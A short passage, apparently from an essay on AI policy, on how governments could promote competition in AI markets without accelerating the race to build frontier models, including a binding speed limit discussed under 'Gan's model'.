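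Governments can also encourage competition in parts of the industry where new firms don't join the race to build frontier models. Dozens of companies can run the same open-weight model and compete on price without training a frontier model, and application makers can compete while using the same few models. Making cloud services cheaper is a less clear case, because frontier developers would use some of the savings to train larger models.

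A binding limit on speed would ease the conflict more directly. Under the common rule in Gan's model, the number of labs no longer affects how much delay each will accept, so a government could welcome new developers without speeding up the race. The government would need to see what each developer had built but not released, and foreign developers would also have to accept the limit.
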